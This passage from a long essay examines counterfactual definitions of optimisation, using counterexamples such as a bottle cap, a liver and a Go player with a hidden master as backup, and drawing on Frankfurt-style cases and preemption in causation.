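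The method can pick out too much. Changing several empty cells far from the gun might create a moving pattern that crosses the grid and destroys the gun, much as an asteroid might destroy a city. Altair wouldn't count those empty cells as part of the gun, and he hopes that changing one cell at a time will avoid most such cases. But if either of two components is enough to keep a machine working, changing one at a time has no effect, so the test misses both. Some optimisers also have no particular location. For example, no single square mile of the Earth contains natural selection, because if we destroyed all the life there, it would eventually grow back from elsewhere.

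### Comparing with a default distribution

A theory of optimisation might give us a standard unit for measuring optimisation, as Claude Shannon's theory did for information with the bit. The natural starting point is the do-nothing default distribution from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, here called p. A second distribution, q, gives the probabilities of outcomes with the system at work. We can easily extend Yudkowsky's measure to this case by scoring each outcome by how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be under p, then averaging the scores using the probabilities in q.

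This average has some unwelcome properties. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one-third. They score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. A system that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A system that tosses a coin between the worst outcome and the best has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. A system that changes nothing, so that q equals p, still scores 0.72 bits.

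The obvious remedy is to take account of how much better one outcome is than another. One proposed measure does this by measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome. It calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, then takes minus the logarithm of that share, as before. But the second-best of three outcomes always scores zero, however close it is to the best, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. The measure is also sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 4 and 8, the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits.

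John Wentworth's approach turns the utility function into a probability distribution, in which an outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between q and this distribution. The cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe outcomes from q using a code designed for the utility-based distribution. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a new unit, because each bit saved is one unit of utility gained. Doubling all the utilities therefore doubles the number of bits saved. Altair had earlier suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the original expected utility, like a percentage return. Doubling the utilities doesn't change this ratio, but adding 5 to all of them does.

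These failures suggest a list of conditions that a good measure should meet:

- **Continuity.** A tiny change in p, q or the utilities changes the score only slightly.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- **Shifting.** Adding the same number to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- **Zero.** The score is zero if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
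- **Monotonicity.** A higher expected utility under q always gives a higher score.
- **Linearity.** If chance decides between two distributions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

A seventh condition is informal. The measure should be interesting, meaning it reveals something expected utility doesn't, and it should not behave strangely, as the measure with the impossible catastrophe does.

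The trouble is that the six formal conditions leave almost no freedom. By linearity, the score must be an average over outcomes, with some fixed number v attached to each. By monotonicity, v must rank all gambles in the same order as the original utilities u. A standard theorem of decision theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that two utility functions which rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The zero condition then fixes the constant. What remains is

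score = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) ÷ c

where c is a positive number that can depend on p and u but not on q. The scaling condition requires c to double when the utilities double. One could use the gap between the best and worst utilities, for example. This is just the subtraction from the original template in different units, so it fails the demand for something interesting.

The argument doesn't fully prove that all seven conditions conflict, since nobody has defined "interesting" and a clever choice of c might be illuminating. For example, c could be the standard deviation of utility under the default, so that the score would measure the gain relative to the ordinary variation in outcomes. But the six formal conditions, taken strictly, already contradict one another. Repeatedly halving all the utilities must leave the score unchanged, yet it brings the utilities closer and closer to complete indifference,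 where every outcome is worth the same and the score must be zero. By continuity, every score would then have to be zero, which violates monotonicity. To avoid this, one has to exclude complete indifference from the start.

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up linearity. His idea begins with a measure of disturbance that takes no account of goals, and credits a system with the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good as the actual one. Disturbance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

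D(p‖r) = sum over outcomes of p(x) × log₂(p(x) ÷ r(x))

Garrabrant's score is the smallest value of D(p‖r) among all distributions r whose expected utility is at least as high as that of q. A system that changes the world drastically for a small gain in expected utility is scored only on that gain, because a smaller change would have achieved as much. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

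Suppose a room has a one-in-four chance of being tidy by default, and a robot raises this to three in four. The smallest sufficient disturbance is the change the robot made, and the formula gives 0.79 bits. Raising the chance only to one in two would score 0.19 bits. Outside extreme cases, such as complete indifference, the score satisfies the five formal conditions other than linearity. But a robot that makes the room tidy with certainty gets an infinite score, because D(p‖r) is infinite whenever r assigns zero probability to an outcome that p allows. Using D(r‖p) instead would give the certain result 2 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

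## Things that pass the tests but are not optimisers

Filan (2018) objects to counterfactual definitions with two examples, the cap of a water bottle and his own liver. Each makes a large difference to whether some goal is achieved, but hardly anyone would say that it steers towards that goal.

### The bottle cap

Filan credits the bottle cap to Abram Demski, who thought of it while they were discussing the idea. The argument runs as follows:

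1. The definition counts a system as an optimiser for any goal to which it makes a large difference.
2. Without the cap, the water would probably leave the bottle, by evaporating or because someone knocked the bottle over. The same would happen if the cap were loose or had a hole in it. With the cap on, the water stays in far more reliably.
3. The definition therefore implies that the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle.
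4. But the cap is only a rigid object, designed by an optimiser who wanted the water to stay there.
5. So the definition is wrong.

The second step is hard to deny. After a week in a rucksack, a litre bottle of water might on average still hold 990 millilitres with its cap on, 300 with no cap and 500 with a hole in the cap. The cap then scores 690 compared with no cap and 490 compared with a cap with a hole. *Defining optimization* lists the cap among its difficult cases for a similar reason. Adding a cap is a very small change, but it drastically reduces the number of places where the water could end up.

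The rearrangement test excludes the cap if we randomise its behaviour rather than its parts. A cap can do only one thing, so choosing its behaviour at random changes nothing and X is zero.

Yudkowsky's definition excludes the cap in another way. It applies only where calling something an optimiser is the simpler description, and a cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan accepted that this makes the cap a less compelling counterexample, but he was uneasy about the condition itself. A chess program with a dozen strange bugs might play worse than it should in complicated ways that are all easy to predict from its source code. The code may describe its play better than saying that it is trying to win, but the program should surely still count as an optimiser.

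### The liver

If Filan's liver were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. As long as the rest of his body works as it actually does, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make the balance much higher. The liver therefore does better for his bank balance than nearly all the alternatives, including other behaviours of the same organ. Randomising its behaviour excluded the cap, but it doesn't exclude the liver, which is far too complex to dismiss as a rigid object. A liver could do a great many things, and most of them would be fatal.

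Nevertheless, it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance. Filan finds it more accurate to say that the liver breaks down harmful substances and makes proteins and the chemicals needed for digestion, though he concedes that this describes its behaviour less precisely. He presumably means that a list of the liver's jobs leaves out the quantities, whereas someone who treated it as a perfect maximiser of income, and knew everything about the body and the economy, could work out exactly how much of each protein it should make.

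The same liver would pass the test for almost any outcome that depends on its owner staying alive. If he is a compulsive gambler, he will empty his bank account only if his liver keeps working, so the liver passes as an optimiser for losing money, even though it may be identical to a saver's liver.

Philosophers have met a similar problem in defining dispositions such as fragility, the tendency to break. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares this problem with the difficulties of defining goals by counterfactuals. On a simple analysis, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. The dish would break if struck, but only because a person nearby who hates styrofoam would tear it apart. Similarly, the bank balance depends on the liver only because of what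 the owner does with his life.

Tugby also describes a theory of functions that suits the liver better. On this theory, a part has a function if it contributes to some goal of a larger system. For example, shivering contributes to keeping the body at 37 degrees. A liver can therefore contribute to earning money without having that as its own goal. But to apply the theory, we must already know which larger systems have goals, and we were supposed to use the removal test to find that out.

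### Is it enough to say that an optimiser made them?

One commenter on Filan's argument thought the definition needed only a small change. The cap and the liver both come from powerful optimisers with relevant goals, the cap from a designer and the liver from natural selection. Making a large difference to a goal may therefore show that a system is "downstream" of an optimiser for that goal, not that it is one itself.

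Filan agreed that the origin of these objects matters, but rejected the revised definition. Holiday Inns could not exist without the Earth's crust and would have no guests without natural selection, so the definition implies that both are downstream of something that optimises for the number of Holiday Inns. It also implies that Filan's liver is downstream of an optimiser for his income. But evolution favoured organisms that reproduce a lot, and the abilities this produced also help people to earn money, which explains the link between his liver and his income without an optimiser for income having made the liver.

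The commenter then added a requirement that the system be causally downstream of the optimiser. This excludes the crust, which formed billions of years before anyone wanted a hotel. It works less well for the liver, because the state of a middle-aged man's liver depends partly on what he has eaten and drunk. If he lived sensibly so that he could go on working for the income, he helped to produce the liver in its present state.

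Even a perfect account of what it means to be downstream of an optimiser would leave "optimiser" undefined. Something with a maker can also be an optimiser itself, as a chess program is. Tugby discusses a group of twentieth-century theories on which a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a goal. On these theories, a goal-directed machine could come about by accident, and a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer never intended that. This seems right, so something other than the cap's history must disqualify it. A pebble that happened to lodge tightly in the neck of the bottle would have no designer, but it would be no more of an optimiser than the cap.

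Filan saw some hope in the idea of a natural subgoal, a step that some goal naturally requires. For example, digestion might be a subgoal of earning money. Because "subgoal" is a computational notion, he thought studying it might lead to a more computational account of optimisation.

### Looking for a nearer and simpler goal

A second commenter proposed that the definition should account for mediation. A man's liver affects his bank balance by affecting his health, so we should think of it as an optimiser for health. If we held his health fixed and varied his liver, his income would hardly change.

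The liver affects health by changing the composition of the blood, and it changes the blood through countless chemical reactions. If we always prefer the nearer effect, we end up saying that the liver optimises for exactly the physical effects it has, and we could say the same of anything. The commenter therefore wanted to balance nearness against simplicity by penalising complicated goals.

How simple a description is depends partly on what the observer already knows. Most people would need to learn a lot of biology to understand a full description of what the liver does, so "it optimises for health" is a good description for them. A medical scientist finds the full description almost as simple, and it is clearly more accurate. The scientist and most other people would therefore ascribe different goals to the liver without either being wrong.

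Using mediation as the only test would also rule out goals that people do have. If a salesman is paid on commission and we hold his sales fixed, nothing else he does at work will change his pay, but he may still be working for the money. The commenter answered that a goal should compress the description of what a system does. "He wants money" summarises a wide variety of things that a person's brain makes him do, while "health" summarises the liver's activity better than "money" does.

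This is a good way to choose between possible goals for something we already regard as an optimiser, but it doesn't tell us whether the thing is one. The liver still counts as an optimiser, now for health. The cap still counts as an optimiser for keeping water in, because that is already both its nearest effect and a simple one.

### Success in more circumstances

A superintelligent bottle cap that was determined to stay on its bottle, and had manufacturing equipment to help it, would stay on in every circumstance where an ordinary cap does and in many others. People could not expect to get it off. One participant in the discussion inferred that a genuine optimiser succeeds in many more circumstances than an imitation does, including when somebody is working against it.

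This reflects an important limitation of the ordinary bottle cap, which can't screw itself back on if someone takes it off. (Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* excludes the capped bottle on similar grounds, since spilled water doesn't return to it, and rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimiser.) But another participant asked how to count circumstances and how to weight them. A boulder would outperform a person at some tasks in most realistic conditions. For example, a boulder will block a mountain path for a year, while a guard probably won't last through the snow, hunger and boredom.

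The share of changes that a system survives can depend heavily on which changes we count. The smallest stable object in Conway's Game of Life is a block of four live cells in a square. If we remove any one of the four, the rules restore it at the next step. If we instead switch on any one of the 12 cells around the block, the block does not recover, and in most cases it vanishes. So the block survives 4 of the 16 smallest changes to itself and its immediate surroundings. But if it sits in the middle of an otherwise empty grid of 10,000 cells and we count every possible change to a single cell, it survives more than 99 per cent of them, because nearly all of them switch on a distant cell that dies at once.

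The liver raises the same question. Its owner may keep earning through recessions, redundancies and changes of career, and he needs a working liver to do so, so the liver helps to produce an income in a very wide range of circumstances. But if surgeons transplanted it into a monk who had given up money, it would no longer do so. To conclude that the liver is not optimising for income, we have to vary the owner as well as his job, and it is hard to justify that choice without already believing that the owner is the optimiser.

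Considering more circumstances can also suggest too many goals. Tugby describes a cat, first discussed by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, that crouches in front of a mousehole. It would chase a mouse if one came out. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't make cream the goal of its crouching.

### Sensing and choosing

The most promising reply drops the reliance on results and requires an optimiser to have some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of behaving that affect that system, and a connection between the awareness and the behaviour that tends to increase some objective. The cap fails because it senses nothing and has only one way of behaving. The liver senses the state of the blood but not the bank account. The commenter who proposed these conditions granted that the blood is a proxy for the bank account, though a very poor one.

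These conditions give the expected answers for both of Filan's examples, and they allow the liver to be an optimiser for something in the blood. They also fit Filan's view that a better definition would refer to a system's internal details. But their key terms are vague. Someone who never looks at his bank statements may still be trying to get rich, guided by his payslips and the size of his bonuses. Those are proxies too, and the conditions do not specify how good a proxy must be.

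"Option" is even harder to define. The same commenter considered the bubbles in a liquid, which move towards regions of lower pressure. Whether they count as optimisers for reaching low pressure depends on whether we say they have the option of moving in another direction. He accepted this vagueness, since it might sometimes be useful to treat bubbles as optimisers. Natural selection is a more serious problem. Most people in this debate regard it as an optimiser, but it has no obvious sensor, and it isn't clear what its options would be.

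### A book and its authors

A related puzzle, raised in a LessWrong post, is whether the Bible optimised the world. History would have gone very differently without it, so it passes the removal test for many outcomes, but perhaps the people who wrote it were the optimisers. The same post raises this puzzle about an imaginary being that everyone believes in. We can't remove a being that doesn't exist, so we can only compare the world with one in which nobody believes in it.

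One reply was that we don't have to choose between the book and its authors, because credit need not add up to 100 per cent. If a chain has ten links and would break if any one of them did, each link is fully responsible for the chain's holding, which makes 1,000 per cent in all. This is correct about counterfactual differences. The thermostat and the boiler, for example, each had the same R as the pair. But it makes the puzzle about steering worse, because if every link gets full credit, credit can't distinguish between the parchment and an author who wrote on it to try to convert people.

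The book also affected things it was almost certainly not written to affect, such as the income of printers. In the same discussion, a commenter accepted that an asteroid performs optimisation when it hits a planet, because the collision would not have happened without it. This position is consistent, but it makes "optimiser" mean little more than "cause".

### Bubbles in boiling water

Perhaps the search for a better definition is misguided because optimisers exist only in the minds of people who see human qualities in things. One of Filan's commenters argued for this by comparing a bacterium with a bubble in boiling water. The bacterium moves towards sugar, grows, divides and dies. The bubble forms, rises towards lower pressure, grows, sometimes splits or merges with another, and disappears at the surface. Their outward behaviour is very similar. Yet few people want to protect bubbles,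 and the commenter thought this was because we know how bubbles work and can make more whenever we like. If we understood a worm as well as we understand boiling water, its wriggling might not look like an agent's behaviour either.

Filan replied with a counterexample, an algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It is a method for choosing among slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. In its standard form, it gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest:

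score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of plays and n is the number of times the algorithm has played that machine. The second term is a bonus that is larger for machines it has played less often. Suppose that, after 100 plays, one machine has paid an average of 0.5 over 80 plays and another 0.4 over 20. Their scores are about 0.84 and 1.08, so the algorithm plays the second machine next, in case its true average is higher than it looks. Filan can understand such a system down to the physical level and reproduce it at will, but it still seems to him to be an optimisation algorithm.

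The commenter wondered whether Filan was describing an agent that follows the algorithm rather than a physical system, but admitted that he might have misunderstood. A computer running UCB is a physical system, so Filan's example does refute the claim that things seem like optimisers only while we don't understand them. It doesn't refute the broader claim that optimisers exist only in our descriptions, since people can project human qualities onto things they understand well. Another participant answered that claim better by asking whether any concepts exist outside the human mind. If "liver" and "bubble" are equally our own inventions, the sceptic's objection isn't specific to "optimiser", and we can still ask which things the word should cover.

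If the word "optimiser" should cover the chess program but not the cap, then making a large difference to a goal is not enough to make something an optimiser for it. A defender of the tests could still keep them as one requirement among several, such as having a sensor or a reasonably simple goal. The cap and the liver don't refute that weaker position, because they don't show that something can steer towards a goal without making a difference to it.

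## Optimisers that fail the tests because of a hidden backup

A system might steer towards a goal without making any difference to the result. Philosophers have discussed a very similar possibility since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt used it to attack a principle about moral responsibility. Filan later used the same idea against the counterfactual tests.

### Frankfurt's argument

According to the principle, people are morally responsible only for acts that they could have avoided. In Filan's version of the argument, from *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Alice considers whether to kill Bob, decides to do it and shoots him. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activated, because she made the decision herself. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, yet she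 seems fully responsible for it, and if she is, the principle is false.

Frankfurt's original cases, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), begin with threats. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he goes ahead. If the threat frightened him so badly that he forgot his earlier decision, he acted only out of fear and isn't responsible. If he is so stubborn that no threat could move him, he is responsible, but the threat took no alternatives away from him. The argument depends on a third version of Jones, a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat but acted only on his earlier decision.

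One could object that even this Jones was free to defy the threat and suffer the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. Black watches Jones closely, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide against the action, he will make him decide to do it and carry it out. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, and readers can choose whatever method they think would leave Jones no alternative. In the example, Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. A machine or blind natural forces could replace Black. Frankfurt learned afterwards that Robert Nozick had described a similar example in lectures.

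Frankfurt also explains why Black is irrelevant. Black's readiness to step in makes it impossible for Jones to do otherwise, but it plays no part in why Jones acts. Without Black, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons. An excuse should mention something that helps explain the act, and Jones's inability to do otherwise doesn't. Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with a narrower one, under which a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. Alice shot Bob because she had decided to, so she can't use that excuse.

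*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* describes arguments of this kind as having two stages. One first tells a story in which Jones is plainly responsible, filling in the details to suit one's own theory of free will, and then adds Black. Since Black does nothing, it is hard to see how adding him could change everyone's judgement that Jones is responsible.

### A master behind the player

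Filan does the same with an optimiser. He imagines that he is a fairly good Go player choosing moves to win. Without his knowledge, Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. Shin is a famous master and the number one player, according to Lantz in *go lives*. If Filan starts playing really bad moves, or suddenly dies or vanishes, Shin will take over and do an even better job of winning.

The argument probably dates from the spring or summer of 2024. A reply by Martín Soto, another LessWrong contributor, appears in *All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies* between a comment about the AI model Claude 3 Sonnet and a later discussion of Llama 3.1 as a recent release.

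Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Let the Go player who beats her opponent in 70 games out of 100 take Filan's seat. An empty chair would win none of those games and Shin would win 98. If there is no backup, the removal test gives her a score of 0.70 for winning. With Shin behind her, it gives

R = 0.70 − 0.98 = −0.28

She thinks the same thoughts and plays the same moves in both cases. For the goal of losing, the sign flips to give a score of +0.28, so by this test she is an optimiser for losing. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong.

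The result changes with the strength of the backup:

| Who would take over | Win rate if she vanished | R for winning | R for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| A beginner | 0.20 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Her equal | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Shin | 0.98 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

The case with an equally strong backup is closest to Frankfurt's, because the player's side then has the same chances whether she plays or not. A graded version of the test also goes wrong when the backup is a beginner. The player still passes, but she loses two-sevenths of her score because of a backup who never plays.

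The rearrangement test has the same problem. If we scramble the player's atoms, Shin takes over at once and X is again −0.28. If we only randomise her moves, he has to notice that she is playing badly, and by then she has damaged her position. If he steps in after five bad moves and still wins 95 per cent of the time, X is −0.25. If he is less alert and steps in so late that he wins only 30 per cent of the time, X is +0.40. Her score therefore depends on how alert Shin is, even though he does nothing in the actual game.

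Strictly, R is an average over all the games she might play, and in a few of them she might blunder badly enough to bring Shin in. Suppose this happens in 10 games out of 100, all of which she would have lost, and Shin rescues half of them. Her side now wins 75 games, and R is −0.23. The player still gets a negative score, although Shin works only in those 10 games and is as idle as Black in the other 90.

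A defender of the test could accept the result and say that someone whose side would do better without her isn't optimising for its victory. But on this view, if Shin left the room halfway through the game, the player would change from an optimiser for losing into an optimiser for winning without noticing anything or playing a different move. Some properties do depend on other people in this way. A man can become the tallest person in a room because someone else leaves. Being indispensable is another such property, and R is a good measure of it, which would be useful to a team captain deciding whom to drop. It is much harder to believe that what the player is trying to do, and how well she does it, could depend on who is standing behind her. Filan originally hoped to recognise an optimiser by studying its internal workings, but studying the player's brain would not show whether Shin was there.

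### A weight that passes the test

A hidden bystander can also make an inert object pass. Suppose, in an example that is not Filan's, that a lead weight sits on a shelf in the club where the game takes place. If anyone removes the weight, a saboteur will try to get the player's side disqualified by setting off the fire alarm, and he nearly always succeeds. Her side wins 70 games out of 100 with the weight on the shelf and only 5 without it.

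The weight therefore has an R of 0.65 for winning. If Shin is also in the room, the player has an R of −0.28, so the lead weight scores far higher on the removal test than the person choosing the moves. The bottle cap holds the water in because it is rigid and in the right place, but nothing about the weight suits it to winning at Go. A vase would have worked just as well if the saboteur had happened to choose one.

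Whether the weight passes the rearrangement test depends on how the saboteur monitors it. If he has a pressure switch under the weight, we can grind the lead to powder and leave it in a heap on the switch, and nothing will happen, so X is zero. If he watches the weight's shape through the window, he will set off the alarm when the shape disappears, and X is 0.65.

### A baseline with no optimisers

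Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power handles Shin better than R and X do, because its baseline contains no optimisation and so excludes Shin's skill as well as the player's. If we again fill the board at random, each side is ahead half the time, so a win by the player's side counts as one bit whether or not Shin is in the room. The weight and the saboteur don't change this number either.

However, the measure no longer concerns the player in particular. If she had fallen asleep and Shin had played the whole game, the win would still count as one bit of optimisation. To find out whose optimisation it was, we have to look at how the game was actually played. Constructing the baseline can also be difficult. If the baseline is the same room with all the optimisation taken out, we have to know that the man behind the chair is an optimiser and that the lead figure on the shelf is not. We don't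 need to know about Shin if we only count arrangements of stones.

Yudkowsky's other suggestion, ranking plans by their expected utility, is vulnerable to the hidden backup. Suppose the player has 1,024 possible plans, and all except the one she chooses are bad enough to bring Shin to the board early enough to help. Without Shin, hers is the best plan and scores 10 bits. With Shin, each of the others gives her side a 98 per cent chance of winning, while hers gives it only 70 per cent. All 1,024 plans are then at least as good as hers, so she scores zero. She scores 10 bits again if we calculate expected utility from her beliefs, since she doesn't know that playing badly would help. But then we need to know what she believes, which the outcome-based measure doesn't require.

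Filan mentions another definition, from Flint's *The ground of optimization*, that handles his example. It applies to a whole physical system that contains both the optimiser and the thing it optimises, so it doesn't involve removing the player. Filan thinks this definition would count him as optimising to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

### Perhaps the player has another goal

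Soto wasn't sure that the counterexample succeeds. He argued that if the player's final goal is for her side to win, then by not letting Shin play she is optimising for that goal less well than she could. She may still be optimising a great deal, but for something else, such as winning by herself or having fun.

If we change the goal to her winning by her own play, Shin's victories don't count, and R returns to 0.70. This would be the right goal to ascribe to many club players, who wouldn't enjoy a game that a professional won for them and would regard the help as cheating.

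But suppose she is playing for prize money to pay for her son's operation, in a contest that allows substitutes. She would gladly give up her seat to a better player, but doesn't know that one is there. It would then be wrong to describe her goal as "winning by herself", because that implies she would turn Shin away if he offered to play. She can also be trying to get her side to win even though she doesn't use him. A man who takes the slower of two roads to hospital because he has never heard of the faster one is still trying to get there quickly. Soto's point about shortcomings shows only that she could do better, whereas a score of +0.28 for losing implies that she is an optimiser for losing.

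Adding "by herself" to the goal also makes the test too easy to pass, since we could do the same for any object. A bottle cap makes a large difference to whether water stays in the bottle *by means of this cap*. In general, a system that doesn't exist can't bring anything about, so R for the goal "S brings about G" will be positive whenever S has any chance of bringing about G. And if "brings about" means steering, we have to know what S steers towards before we can apply the test, so we can't use the test to find that out.

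To avoid contrived goals, Soto requires goals to be simple in some background language, such as the concepts that people ordinarily use. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a mathematical criterion that does this. Requiring simplicity rules out the goal of playing exactly these 120 moves in this order, but not the goal of losing, because "lose the game" is as simple as "win the game". If we weighed simplicity against R, we would choose "win by herself", with a score of 0.70, over "lose", with 0.28, unless the penalty for the extra words was large. Neither goal is correct for the mother who needs the prize money.

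Soto thought it was fundamentally right to treat optimisation as relative to a goal. The real difficulty, in his view, is that agents can be mistaken, as the player is about who is behind her. He gave the example of another Alice, who has lived her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and have given her every kind of proof over the years. They are deceiving her, and the button actually destroys beautiful paintings. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly.

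If each press destroys one painting and she presses the button ten times a day, the world has ten fewer paintings a day than it would have without her. By the removal test, and by a naive use of Kosoy's criterion, her goal is to destroy paintings. This example doesn't need a backup. As in the Go case, an agent chooses sensibly given the available evidence, but the situation makes those choices counterproductive.

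Soto proposes averaging over all the worlds in which Alice might find herself. When someone has overwhelming evidence that a button creates paintings, it usually does. If the button creates a painting in 99 out of 100 such worlds and destroys one in the other, each press adds 0.98 paintings on average, so Alice counts as an optimiser for paintings. By the same calculation, the Go player also counts as an optimiser. If a master is secretly waiting behind one club player in a million, her average R is almost exactly 0.70.

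It is hard to decide which probabilities to use. We could use a single prior (a fixed set of starting probabilities) for every agent, but agents who began with different probabilities would then look silly to us. A villager who believes that a certain charm prevents floods may spend weeks making charms, and by our probabilities he is doing almost nothing about floods. Alternatively, we could extract each agent's own probabilities. Soto calls the underlying difficulty ontology identification (working out the concepts in which an agent represents the world). He considers it the core problem, though he added that his account reflected the best understanding of a year earlier.

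A test that relies on extracting a system's beliefs requires much more than comparing outcomes. A thermostat has no beliefs to extract, or at most one about the temperature. Reading the beliefs of a person or a neural network requires knowledge of their internal workings, which the removal test seemed to make unnecessary.

Averaging over possible worlds also helps only if backups are rare, but they are often normal. An airliner has two pilots. If the captain vanished during the flight, the first officer would land the aircraft, so the captain's R for a safe landing is close to zero, and so is the first officer's. If both vanished, the aircraft would probably crash. Each pilot gets almost no credit because either is enough, unlike the thermostat and the boiler, which each got full credit because the room needed both to be warm. The captain is nevertheless steering the aircraft towards the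 runway. He isn't mistaken about the backup, since he knows the first officer is sitting next to him, and he need not care which of them does the landing.

The example also shows that the backup has to be idle but doesn't have to be secret. If the captain flew carelessly because he was relying on the first officer to correct him, the first officer would be part of the explanation of how the flight went, much like the threat that terrified Jones.

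### Do the replies to Frankfurt help?

Philosophers have been trying to defend the principle about responsibility for more than fifty years, and a defender of the counterfactual tests might hope to borrow their arguments. One argument is that Jones does have a small alternative, which philosophers call a "flicker of freedom". He could have shown the sign that would have brought Black in, or performed the action under Black's control instead of on his own. Frankfurt granted that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own. A defender of the principle can then say that Jones is responsible for acting on his own, which he could have avoided. Critics answer that the flicker may be only an involuntary twitch, which would be too little to make anyone responsible.

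The flicker reply also applies to the Go player, but it brings back the goal of winning by herself and the weakness that came with it. If she vanished, a different person would sit in her chair, play different moves and probably win by a larger margin, so a defender of the removal test can always find some detail of the game that depends on her. But the weight on the shelf also affects the details of what happens, as does every other object in the room. In the debate about responsibility, everyone agrees that Jones makes decisions, and the question is what he is responsible for. The tests, however, were supposed to identify the optimisers in the first place, and flickers can't do this if everything has them.

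A second reply is about how Black knows when to step in. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) names David Widerker and Robert Kane among the philosophers who argued that cases like Frankfurt's are fundamentally flawed. Their objection takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Black has to rely on some sign that comes before Jones's decision. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to choose one option, and never when he was about to choose the other.
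2. Suppose the sign guarantees what Jones will decide. His decision is then determined in advance, and someone who thinks that determinism excludes responsibility won't agree that he is responsible.
3. Suppose instead that the sign doesn't guarantee it. Jones can then still decide otherwise after Black has relied on the sign, so he has an alternative after all.
4. Either way, the case doesn't show that a person can be responsible without having an alternative.

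Frankfurt had partly anticipated this. He argued that any plausible account of decisions allows for causal links between earlier and later phases, and that the example doesn't require still earlier events to determine the earlier phases. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* offers a new case meant to be immune to the objection.

The dilemma has hardly any force against the Go case. The half that appeals to determinism depends on the view that determined people aren't responsible, and nobody holds the corresponding view about optimisers. A chess program on an ordinary computer is a standard example of an optimiser, even though its code and inputs completely determine its moves. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) separates these issues even for responsibility, arguing that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require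 control.

The half of the objection about unreliable signs is also weak, because Shin doesn't have to predict that the player will vanish or play badly. He can wait until it happens, since the result of the game is still open at that point. He also doesn't have to guarantee a win, because R compares averages, and a backup who wins 98 per cent of the time is good enough to turn her score negative. The objection does apply if he reacts too late. If the player loses the game on the last move, Shin can't save it, so scrambling only that move would show her making a difference. A machine that checked each of her moves before she could play it, and replaced the bad ones, wouldn't have this limitation.

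A more radical objection is that Frankfurt's cases don't make sense. Maria Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, points out that they all need a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action she can't avoid performing, and argues that this is inconsistent with our concept of acting. If she is right, the chip in the first Alice's brain could have made her finger pull the trigger, but the movement would not have been her action. Alice would then have had an alternative to shooting Bob, which was not to act at all.

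Even if this objection is right, it doesn't affect the Go case, because nobody makes the player do anything. Shin's moves would be his own ordinary actions. He has to secure the result, whereas the chip has to secure a particular person's action. Filan's conclusion about optimisers could therefore hold even if Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility is wrong.

Frankfurt's explanation of why Black doesn't matter may help a defender of the tests more than any of the replies to him. If we take Black out of the story, Jones acts exactly as before. We could likewise take Shin out of the room, then compare the game with and without the player, which gives her a score of 0.70. Philosophers of causation would call her situation preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a waiting second cause would otherwise have produced. One of their ways of dealing with preemption is to hold the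 backup fixed.

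## Repairing the tests: holding the backup fixed, or cutting the feedback

The Go player's removal score for winning is 0.70 with no backup and −0.28 with Shin as her backup, although he never touches a stone. One way to repair the test is to still compare the game with and without her, but stop Shin from responding to her absence. Another is to leave her at the board and break the link between her actions and what is happening around her.

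### Preemption

The idea of freezing Shin comes from work on causation, where the simplest counterfactual test has the same trouble with backups. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, says that one actual event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He thinks dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. An event is also a cause if a chain of events leads from it to the effect, with each event depending on the one before.

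In cases of preemption, the effect depends on neither the actual cause nor the waiting one, but a chain of dependence leads to it only from the actual cause. The Go player's win doesn't depend on her sitting down, since Shin would have played instead. But her last move depends on her sitting down, and the win may depend on her last move, because a blunder then would leave Shin no time to recover. So a chain leads to the win from her but not from Shin.

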